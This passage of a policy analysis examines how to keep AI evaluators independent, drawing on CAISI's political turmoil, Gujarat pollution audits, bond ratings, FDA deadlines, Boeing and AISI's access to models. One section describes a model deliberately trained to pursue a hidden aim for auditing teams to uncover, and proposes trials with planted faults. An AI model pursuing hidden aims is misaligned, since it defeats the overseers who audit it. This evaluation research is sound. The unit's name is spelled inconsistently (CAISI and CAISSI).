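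The commission has since worked faster. Its staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about nine months ahead of the original schedule. But a bipartisan 2024 law had already required the NRC to become more efficient, and critics had complained for years that its reviews were needlessly slow. Faster approval is therefore weak evidence of political pressure. To detect such pressure, one would have to check whether reviewers dropped safety questions they used to pursue.

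In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to follow his policy priorities and submit their major rules to White House review. Defenders of presidential control argue that less has changed than it seems. An analysis from AEI, a free-market think tank, suggests that the order can be seen as formalising what was already happening. The review may also improve the agencies' decisions, since they have often been behind on economic analysis. This point is reasonable for rules with measurable costs, but it doesn't apply to safety findings, because a president's priorities don't affect whether a reactor's cooling system works.

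### CAISSI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has almost none of these protections. Its director has no fixed term, and it sits inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the unit, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and asked it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September, CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance. The finding may well be correct, but the department that published it had an interest in American models coming out ahead.

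In April 2026 the administration hired Burns as director and dismissed him within days over his past work for Anthropic. A concern about conflicts of interest would be legitimate, and a cooling-off rule might also have excluded him. But such a rule would have applied to former employees of every developer, and he would have known about it before taking the job. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the dismissal could have been a precaution, a reprisal or both.

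His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, which the government confirmed on July 20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). This is extreme turnover by Cukierman and colleagues' measure, since even Argentina's central bank governors lasted a year on average. In November the unit still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

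The unit also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The halt is a matter of public record, but the account of a June order from the administration comes from press reports. Losing two directors in four months might have led the unit to publish less even without an order, though that would more likely slow its reports than end them.

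Accounts of who now directs the staff come mainly from unnamed officials. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site, in which a White House official said three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had already invited the two men in April, the month Burns joined and left, to help manage the unit.

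On November 8 the Associated Press (AP) reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which attributes the claim to two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. The White House didn't respond to AP's specific questions about the unit.

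The two stories may describe the same arrangement. They are more convincing together because a White House official who defended the move and former officials who were worried about reprisals gave much the same account. But neither outlet published a document setting out the new reporting line, so its details remain uncertain.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, as similar closeness did for Britain's institute in 2023. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISSI finding, but this is only mildly reassuring because the public can no longer read the reports that might reveal a change.

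### Evidence that would settle the matter

The simplest test for CAISSI would be to compare its work before and after a change in its legal protection. Researchers would need a list of every model it had tested, the date of each test and what it published. They could then see whether it published less often or more slowly after the White House became involved, and whether bad results about American models went unpublished more often than bad results about Chinese ones. Congress could request the list without asking for sensitive details of the tests.

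A change in findings is harder to interpret, because the models change too. If CAISI reported fewer dangers in 2027 than in 2025, the reason might be that developers had improved their safeguards. Researchers could compare its findings with AISI's on the same models, as long as the British body's own position hadn't changed in the meantime.

The number of models tested would be small, so a fall in agreement could be due to chance. Suppose CAISSI and AISI agreed on nine of ten models before the change and on only five of ten afterwards. Even if the change had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The direction of the disagreements would therefore be important. Chance would be a poor explanation if CAISSI were the more lenient tester in every new disagreement, and if most of those disagreements were about companies on good terms with the White House.

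Drafts would provide more direct evidence. The Government Accountability Office could compare the testers' first written conclusions with the released version and ask who requested each change. This comparison would reveal softened wording that no statistical comparison could detect. The auditors would also have to rerun some of the tests, because testers might soften their conclusions before writing anything down.

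The *Slaughter* ruling allows a broader test because it weakened the protection of many agencies on the same day and left the Federal Reserve's in place. Researchers could check whether commissioners at the affected agencies began to dissent less, or to overrule their staff more often when a case involved a friend of the president. A good comparison would have to start before early 2025, when President Trump began dismissing commissioners, because others had time to adjust before the ruling.

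## Does it matter who chooses and pays the examiner?

The Institute for Law & AI objects to developers choosing and paying their own examiners. Choosing and paying are separate powers, and a developer may also have the power to end the examiner's work. A restaurant that pays a fixed fee for a council hygiene inspection can't choose the inspector or dismiss one who finds mice. A developer that invites an unpaid evaluator chooses its examiner without paying, and can end the work by withdrawing access to the model. A law could remove any of these powers and leave the others, so it would help to know which does the most damage.

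### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant hired and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

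Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they began with the state's pollution regulator in 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- A lottery chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
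- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

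The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't just be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly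 over a limit, but it ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

The trial can't show which change mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got all the changes together. The plants lost the power to choose, pay and dismiss their auditors, while the auditors got a higher fee and faced rechecks. One hint is that reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, but that comparison is over time, not randomised. There was also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent recheck.

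Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor whose work was never rechecked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Rechecks alone would still leave the auditor with a reason to please the plant that might rehire it. Assigning auditors by lottery would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

Gujarat made part of the package permanent in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits which plant. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that on-site rechecks had still not begun four years later. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them. If the parts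 of the package depend on each other, Gujarat's permanent version may work less well than the trial did.

### Bond ratings

In the 1970s, credit-rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies they rated. In 1970, Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's was paid by the issuers.

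*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and the difference disappeared after S&P switched to charging issuers. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too. For bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang and colleagues report an average increase of about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the temptation to be generous was greatest.

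However, a higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract with the issuer should help an agency get information that investors don't have. Bonsall found that after the switch, agencies that charged issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors.

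Both accounts could be partly right. Private information may also be most useful for weaker companies, so their higher ratings don't prove that S&P was flattering them. The switch also made the issuer a customer that could take its business elsewhere, so the study can't separate the effect of being paid by the issuer from the effect of knowing the issuer could leave.

*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that credit ratings were probably distorted less by issuers paying for them than by regulators relying on them, for instance to decide how much capital a bank needs. In its model, payment by issuers is efficient if disclosure can be forced. The Frontier Act partly meets this condition, because the government would receive the examiner's report directly. But the act would also make the examiner's verdict more valuable to developers, which would increase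 demand for lenient examiners.

### Drug-review fees and deadlines

Drug companies can't choose or dismiss the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their examiner, but since 1992 they have paid it substantial fees to review their products. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications within ten months. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

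In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether the FDA's drug-review deadlines affected safety. They counted how many drugs the agency later withdrew for safety reasons or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious kind. This happened to 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and 3% of 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

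The FDA then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had also omitted many. After the corrections, the gap was smaller but still large, with rates of 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

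The later *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) supports the pattern but makes it harder to interpret. It examined 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Reviewers may approve the obviously good drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones. Drugs approved near deadlines would then have more safety problems even if nobody rushed a decision. Carpenter himself said that no single case could be blamed on the deadline.

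The evidence is also more about deadlines than about fees, since Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded by taxes. A drug company can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision, or take its application to another American regulator. But the industry negotiates performance targets with the FDA every five years, when the fees come up for renewal, so companies may still be able to bargain over how much time the examiners get.

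### Boeing's own engineers

Boeing selected and paid the engineers who checked much of the 737 MAX, and it controlled their careers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA appointed these employees itself under an older system, but under the one Boeing used from 2009, the company selected them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, according to a 2020 investigation by a House of Representatives committee.

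The MAX had new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The committee found that one of Boeing's authorised engineers had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to a faulty sensor. Boeing kept the design, and false readings from that kind of sensor triggered the software in both fatal crashes.

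An independent examiner might also have missed the problem, because two Boeing pilots deceived the FAA about the software, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement. The case therefore can't show how much of the failure was due to delegation, though it does show that an insider's question is of little use if the insider's employer can set it aside.

A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each person an aircraft manufacturer selects to check compliance on the agency's behalf, and lets the agency penalise managers who interfere with that work. Manufacturers still pay the people they select. Congress evidently thought it more urgent to limit the company's control over their selection and careers than to change who pays them.

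### How outside evaluators of AI work now

Some AI evaluators are financially independent of developers but still need their permission to carry out or publish reviews. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review, and it can refuse to cooperate on the next one. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

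| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Mostly METR's donors | Either side |
| Testing by AISI and CAISSI | The government, which uses its own staff | Taxpayers | The government, or a developer that withholds access |
| IVOs under the Frontier Act | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, or the Under Secretary by withdrawing the licence |
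| The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through a fee | A company might be able to leave the scheme |

The harsh tone of METR's review shows that an evaluator can be candid with a company that controls its access. But developers may not invite evaluators they expect to be even harsher, and readers of a published review can't tell which evaluators the developer never asked.

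Most evaluators get much less access than METR did. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about Averi, a new nonprofit that wants to set standards for AI audits, reports that independent auditors can typically use only public interfaces. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, developers should give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free access saves evaluators money, but developers can still favor friendly evaluators.

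### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Participating developers would no longer choose their auditors and would pay them only through the clearinghouse. This is similar to Gujarat's scheme, which assigned auditors by lottery and paid them from a central pool.

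The weak point is that membership is opt-in. A plant in Gujarat's treatment group that disliked its auditor couldn't return to the old rules. If a developer could leave the clearinghouse after a harsh report, it could still end the examiner's work, and the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep its largest contributors happy. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory for frontier developers, or by requiring members to stay for several years.

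The Federation of American Scientists presents the clearinghouse partly as a response to the *Slaughter* ruling. But the president could probably dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse too, and a head loyal to the president could send a lenient auditor to a favoured company. One possible remedy, drawn from Gujarat's software, is to assign auditors by public lottery. The head could not then influence assignments, but could still decide which auditors were accredited.

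Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would keep the money further from the government. Industry and civil society would both have a say in the fund, and the fund would define who qualifies as an independent assessor. Companies would no longer directly control an assessor's fee, but they could still lobby over who qualifies.

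### A levy or a negotiated fee

When an examiner negotiates its fee with a client, its income depends on keeping that client. As an invented example, suppose an examiner expects $10 million in future profit from each client, and a harsh report gives it a 50% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs it $5 million on average. Suppose also that if the examiner is lenient, there is a 20% chance that a recheck exposes the leniency and the examiner loses its licence and the profit from all its clients.

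The risk of losing its licence would cost a lenient examiner an average of $10 million if it had five clients, but only $4 million if it had two. Of the two, only the examiner with two clients would find leniency profitable. The threat of losing a licence is therefore weakest for examiners with few clients, and examiners of frontier AI would have few because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

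Congress could instead impose a levy that developers would have to pay whatever the examiners found. But if each developer could still choose which examiner received the money, a harsh examiner would have just as much to lose. Examiners could report honestly without risking the $5 million only if someone else assigned them and the developer couldn't have them replaced. In this example, who selects and dismisses the examiner matters more than where the money comes from.

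A levy can pay for more thorough tests than a developer would buy, and it stops examiners from competing for work by offering cheaper and shallower audits, as auditors did in Gujarat. But developers could still lobby over its size and conditions. The FDA's experience suggests that Congress should set the rate by a permanent formula and not tie the money to deadlines. Compulsory payment doesn't guarantee strict oversight either, as the complaints about FINRA show.

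### Where the comparison with AI is weak

There are few frontier developers. The Gujarat trial involved hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas CAISI has testing agreements with five companies. A lottery among so few clients would soon send an examiner back to a company it had examined before, or to one where its staff hoped to work. Duflo and colleagues say that concentrated markets can make an examiner's reputation for accuracy more valuable, but that American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems right for AI.

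Qualified examiners are scarce too. *Ecosystem Requirements*, by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, called for more investment in training people to audit AI systems. If only three teams can test a model properly for biological dangers, a lottery that includes ten others will usually pick a team that can't. A developer that wants a thorough examination may choose better than the lottery. The clearinghouse would therefore need demanding accreditation for examiners, and perhaps separate lists of them for biology, cybersecurity and misalignment.

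Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and a few companies dominated, as in aviation. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms do most audits of a company's governance and security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. However, they described who does the auditing in each industry without measuring whether the arrangement worked.

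The most serious difference is in measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney a few days later and see whether the auditor had told the truth. Two honest examiners of an AI model may disagree because they used different prompts or interpreted the same transcript differently. If examiners earned a bonus for matching a second team, they might learn to predict its opinion instead of forming their own. Both teams would then be more likely to make the same errors, and the rechecks would look more reassuring than they should.

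### A trial with planted faults

Researchers could avoid the measurement problem by using models with known faults. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. The exercise tested the teams' skill and methods, but a similar one could test the effect of their incentives.

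For each review, a lottery would separately decide whether the developer or a public body selected the examiner, whether the developer or a levy paid, and whether the developer could replace the examiner afterwards. All examiners would get the same access, time and budget. Researchers would then count the planted faults each examiner reported and record how serious it said they were. They would also compare drafts with final reports, because an examiner may find a fault and then play it down.

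Such a trial could use the same reviews to answer all three questions, because each comparison would split them roughly in half. If examiners chosen by developers missed 50% of the faults and assigned examiners missed 25%, about 120 reviews would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If assigned examiners missed 40% instead, the same chance would require nearly 800 reviews.

For the incentives to be real, examiners chosen by developers would need a prospect of more work, and they couldn't know which models had planted faults. The developer's staff who dealt with them couldn't know either, or they would have no reason to push for a clean report. This would be hard to arrange without a law requiring developers to cooperate.

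Connecticut could run a simpler test in its IVO pilot by letting half of the participating companies choose their examiner, assigning examiners to the rest by lottery, and having a second team recheck a random sample of the reports. The pilot would be too small to detect anything but a very large effect, and the rechecks would have the measurement problem that planted faults avoid. But the state would learn whether developers accept an assigned examiner.

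The results could change what Congress should require. If who paid the examiner made no difference once a lottery had chosen it, developers could pay a fixed fee directly and Congress wouldn't need a levy. If only the threat of replacement mattered, a developer could still choose its examiner, as long as it had to sign a multi-year contract it couldn't end early.

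## Can a regulator learn from AI companies without coming to depend on them?

Even examiners whom the developer can't choose, pay or dismiss have to learn about the model from the people who built it. If they keep their distance, they may misread the evidence, and an ill-informed regulator can do worse than a partly dependent one, as the earlier worked example showed. If they attend the company's meetings every week, they will understand far more, but they may start to see the risks as the company does.

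### Wills's case for supervision

Wills makes the strongest argument for closeness between regulators and AI companies in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He wants governments to supervise AI developers roughly as they supervise banks. A law would forbid companies to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would then receive regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also request internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels.

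Much of what supervisors learned would be unknown outside the company. They might hear that an unreleased model had gained a new ability, or see how the company was using its own models in research. At first, they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

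Officials with such wide rights to information have to use discretion. A frontier developer produces more documents than any team could read, so supervisors must decide what to ask for, and no law can list in advance everything that might look suspicious. If a supervisor notices that two drafts of a safety report describe the same test differently, she can ask for the logs and talk to the engineer who ran the test. The final draft alone would have satisfied a rule that only required the company to file a report. Companies also find it harder to prepare for unexpected questions than for a fixed form.

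Wills also wants supervisors to have discretion over how they respond. They could start with informal advice and get tougher only if it failed. Companies that shared information freely could expect lighter treatment, which would give them a reason to be open.

In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

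Banking gives some reason to doubt that supervision would work. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already had the kind of access that Wills wants for AI, but when the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

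Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when the companies pay much more than the government. Job offers are one cause, but officials may also come to like and admire the people they meet every week. Companies share more when officials promise confidentiality, but then nobody outside can tell whether the officials were too lenient.

His remedies come mostly from banking and nuclear power. Supervisors would move to a different company at least every five years, work partly away from company offices, and wait several years before taking a job with a company they had supervised. They would regularly examine one issue at all the companies at once, which makes it easier to notice if one is getting special treatment. Governments could also divide the work between overlapping agencies, have outsiders review it, hire people with different outlooks, and appoint a devil's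 advocate.

### What AISI gets from the companies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a government can learn through partnership alone. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it evaluate frontier models before deployment. Its recruits from DeepMind and other leading developers helped it win the companies' trust. AISI itself advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff.

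Through this access, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI also publishes research on trends in frontier AI and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other national institutes and private evaluators use. But when AISI finds a weakness, the developer decides what to do about it.

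AISI can also deliver bad news in public. On November 29, 2026, it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and promised to publish it. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the letter described current safety methods as having "significant limitations".

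The companies can't have welcomed this warning, so it is some evidence that AISI's reliance on them hasn't silenced it. But a warning about the whole industry is easier to write than one about a particular company whose next model AISI hopes to test. The letter also suited Burnham, who plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, so it doesn't show whether AISI could publish a finding that he wanted to hide.

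In September 2026 AISI's access to new models proved fragile. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. An administration official said that these were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described the reported loss of access to both companies' newest models as the second blow to AISI that month.

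The administration later changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times relayed on October 12 in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is long enough for a developer to release a model. AISI had done nothing to offend the companies, but its good relations with them didn't protect its access, because that also depended on a foreign government.

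### Would legal powers cost AISI its access?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI shouldn't become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body. The worry is reasonable, because an engineer may tell a visiting researcher that a safeguard works badly, but would probably talk to a lawyer first if the visitor could fine the company. AISI might then receive only what the law required.

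ControlAI wants safety institutes to become independent regulators, but it would put Britain's under a government department, so by "independent" it presumably means independent of the companies. A minister who wanted to attract investment from a developer could still pressure the regulator.

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, objects to treating AISI as a substitute for regulation. AISI's job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government, and it can't force a company to cooperate or to act on a serious risk. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The ten gaps it found in Britain's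 framework include the lack of statutory powers over access and the lack of a power to stop a release.

The government has sent mixed signals. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, but he committed them to none. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham's principles of November 30 provided for independent experts who might work inside the developers.

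A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so a British law could restrict Britain's access to the technology. He spoke after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6 (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

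The Tony Blair Institute worries about losing AI companies' trust, but banks tell their supervisors a great deal even though those supervisors can punish them. Reynolds worries instead that companies will stay away from Britain. A bank with British branches can't easily do that, but an AI developer could release a model in Britain months late, or not at all. The loss of British customers limits this threat, though Britain is a small part of the world market and has less leverage than the United States or the EU.

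The EU may soon provide a test of Reynolds's fear. It will look exaggerated, at least for a market of that size, if the European Commission uses its new power to evaluate general-purpose models and developers still release their newest models in Europe.

A compromise would be to keep testing voluntary in normal circumstances and hold a legal power in reserve, as the October clause might allow. A company would then know that refusing a request could lead to an order. The power would be less useful in a repeat of September's dispute, because a developer that received conflicting orders from London and Washington would almost certainly obey Washington. Britain would also have to decide who held the power. If it were a separate regulator, AISI could remain a technical adviser, but companies would soon notice that whatever they told AISI reached the regulator.

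### What closeness and future jobs do to officials

Research on other industries gives no simple answer about whether closeness makes officials lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses an unusual arrangement in American banking, in which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. They follow a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank can't wait for the gentler examiner.

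Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal supervisors. More banks failed where state supervisors were especially lenient relative to federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State officials seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some of the difference was due to resources. An official with no prospect of personal gain may therefore still go easy on a company because it matters to the local area. Americans who test American models are in a similar position to these state officials. AISI has more distance from American developers, though Britain also wants their investment.

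The prospect of future jobs seems to have influenced examiners at the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners who later left granted significantly more patents to their future employers than to other applicants. They were also more generous to other firms where they might have hoped to work, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. This suggests that the pattern wasn't just a result of firms hiring examiners they got on with. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the office had approved weaker applications.

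Evidence from the SEC is more encouraging. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of toughness included how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms appeared to have been tougher, although some groups, such as lawyers based in Washington, showed signs of the opposite. The SEC didn't assign cases at random, so the most talented lawyers may simply have won more and received better job offers.

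The difference between the patent and SEC results makes sense if officials try to show future employers what those employers want. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who can build a strong case, and it loses nothing when a young SEC lawyer beats another firm's client, whereas a patent applicant wants the patent granted. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* mentions some studies that found industries often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became friendlier to it in their final year in office. The same official could build a reputation for toughness early on and do favours shortly before leaving.

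Someone who tests frontier models for a regulator may well end up working for one of the companies that made them, as in the patent case. But developers hire people to find flaws in their own models, and a tester who discovers a dangerous flaw has shown that skill. The incentive is probably worse for the official who decides whether the flaw should delay the release. Developers have little reason to reward a delay, and the official can't easily prove that it was right. If this is correct, restrictions on future jobs should be strictest for the officials who make these decisions and could be looser for the engineers who run the tests.

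### Money and staff

A regulator that can't afford its own experts has to rely on the companies' experts. CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, which is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, or about $80 million. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, still less than a fifth of AISI's, and calls it too little to assess models reliably. CAISI has also lost its two directors and other staff. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request may have been public-spirited, and a better-funded tester also works faster, but it is uncomfortable for a tester to need a developer's help with its budget.

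Bank supervision gives an idea of what closer oversight would cost. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Similar teams for the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI would need 75 to 100 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year including overheads, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $22.5 million to $30 million, before computing power. CAISI's budget would cover about a third of the $30 million.

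A shortage of staff can also make a strict law ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require the American unit to evaluate models before release. The unit couldn't block a model, and a developer could release the model if the unit didn't finish its evaluation by a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the unit's capacity to keep up with new models. A president or Congress could weaken it by cutting the unit's budget, without changing the law.

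Pay is harder to fix than staff numbers, given the gap Mukunda describes between $150,000 in government and $1.5 million in industry. AISI also pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has brought top technical talent into government. Early access to the most advanced models probably helps attract these experts. If so, AISI could lose some of them as well as the models in another interruption of access like September's.

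### What each remedy would cost

Rotating supervisors between companies limits friendships, but the team loses some knowledge of a company whenever a supervisor moves. Suppose a supervisor needs six months to learn how a developer's systems work and whom to ask about them. Moving every five years would mean spending a tenth of the time learning, which seems acceptable, but moving every year would mean spending half. Technical knowledge about particular models goes out of date quickly, so the main loss would be an understanding of the company's habits, such as which teams tend to be too optimistic. Moving a few team members at a time would preserve most of this understanding. Rotation doesn't help much if officials sympathise with the whole industry or hope to work for the next company they will supervise.

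Cooling-off periods deal with job offers more directly but could be very expensive for officials. By Mukunda's figures, a tester who had to stay out of industry for two years would give up as much as $2.7 million, or 18 years of government salary. Many of the best candidates would never apply. von Knebel makes the same point about narrowing regulators' future careers. The government could limit the ban to companies that the official had examined recently, or pay the official during the wait. A narrow ban works best if each team covers only one developer, because a specialist in biological risks who had tested every developer's models would be barred from working for any of them.

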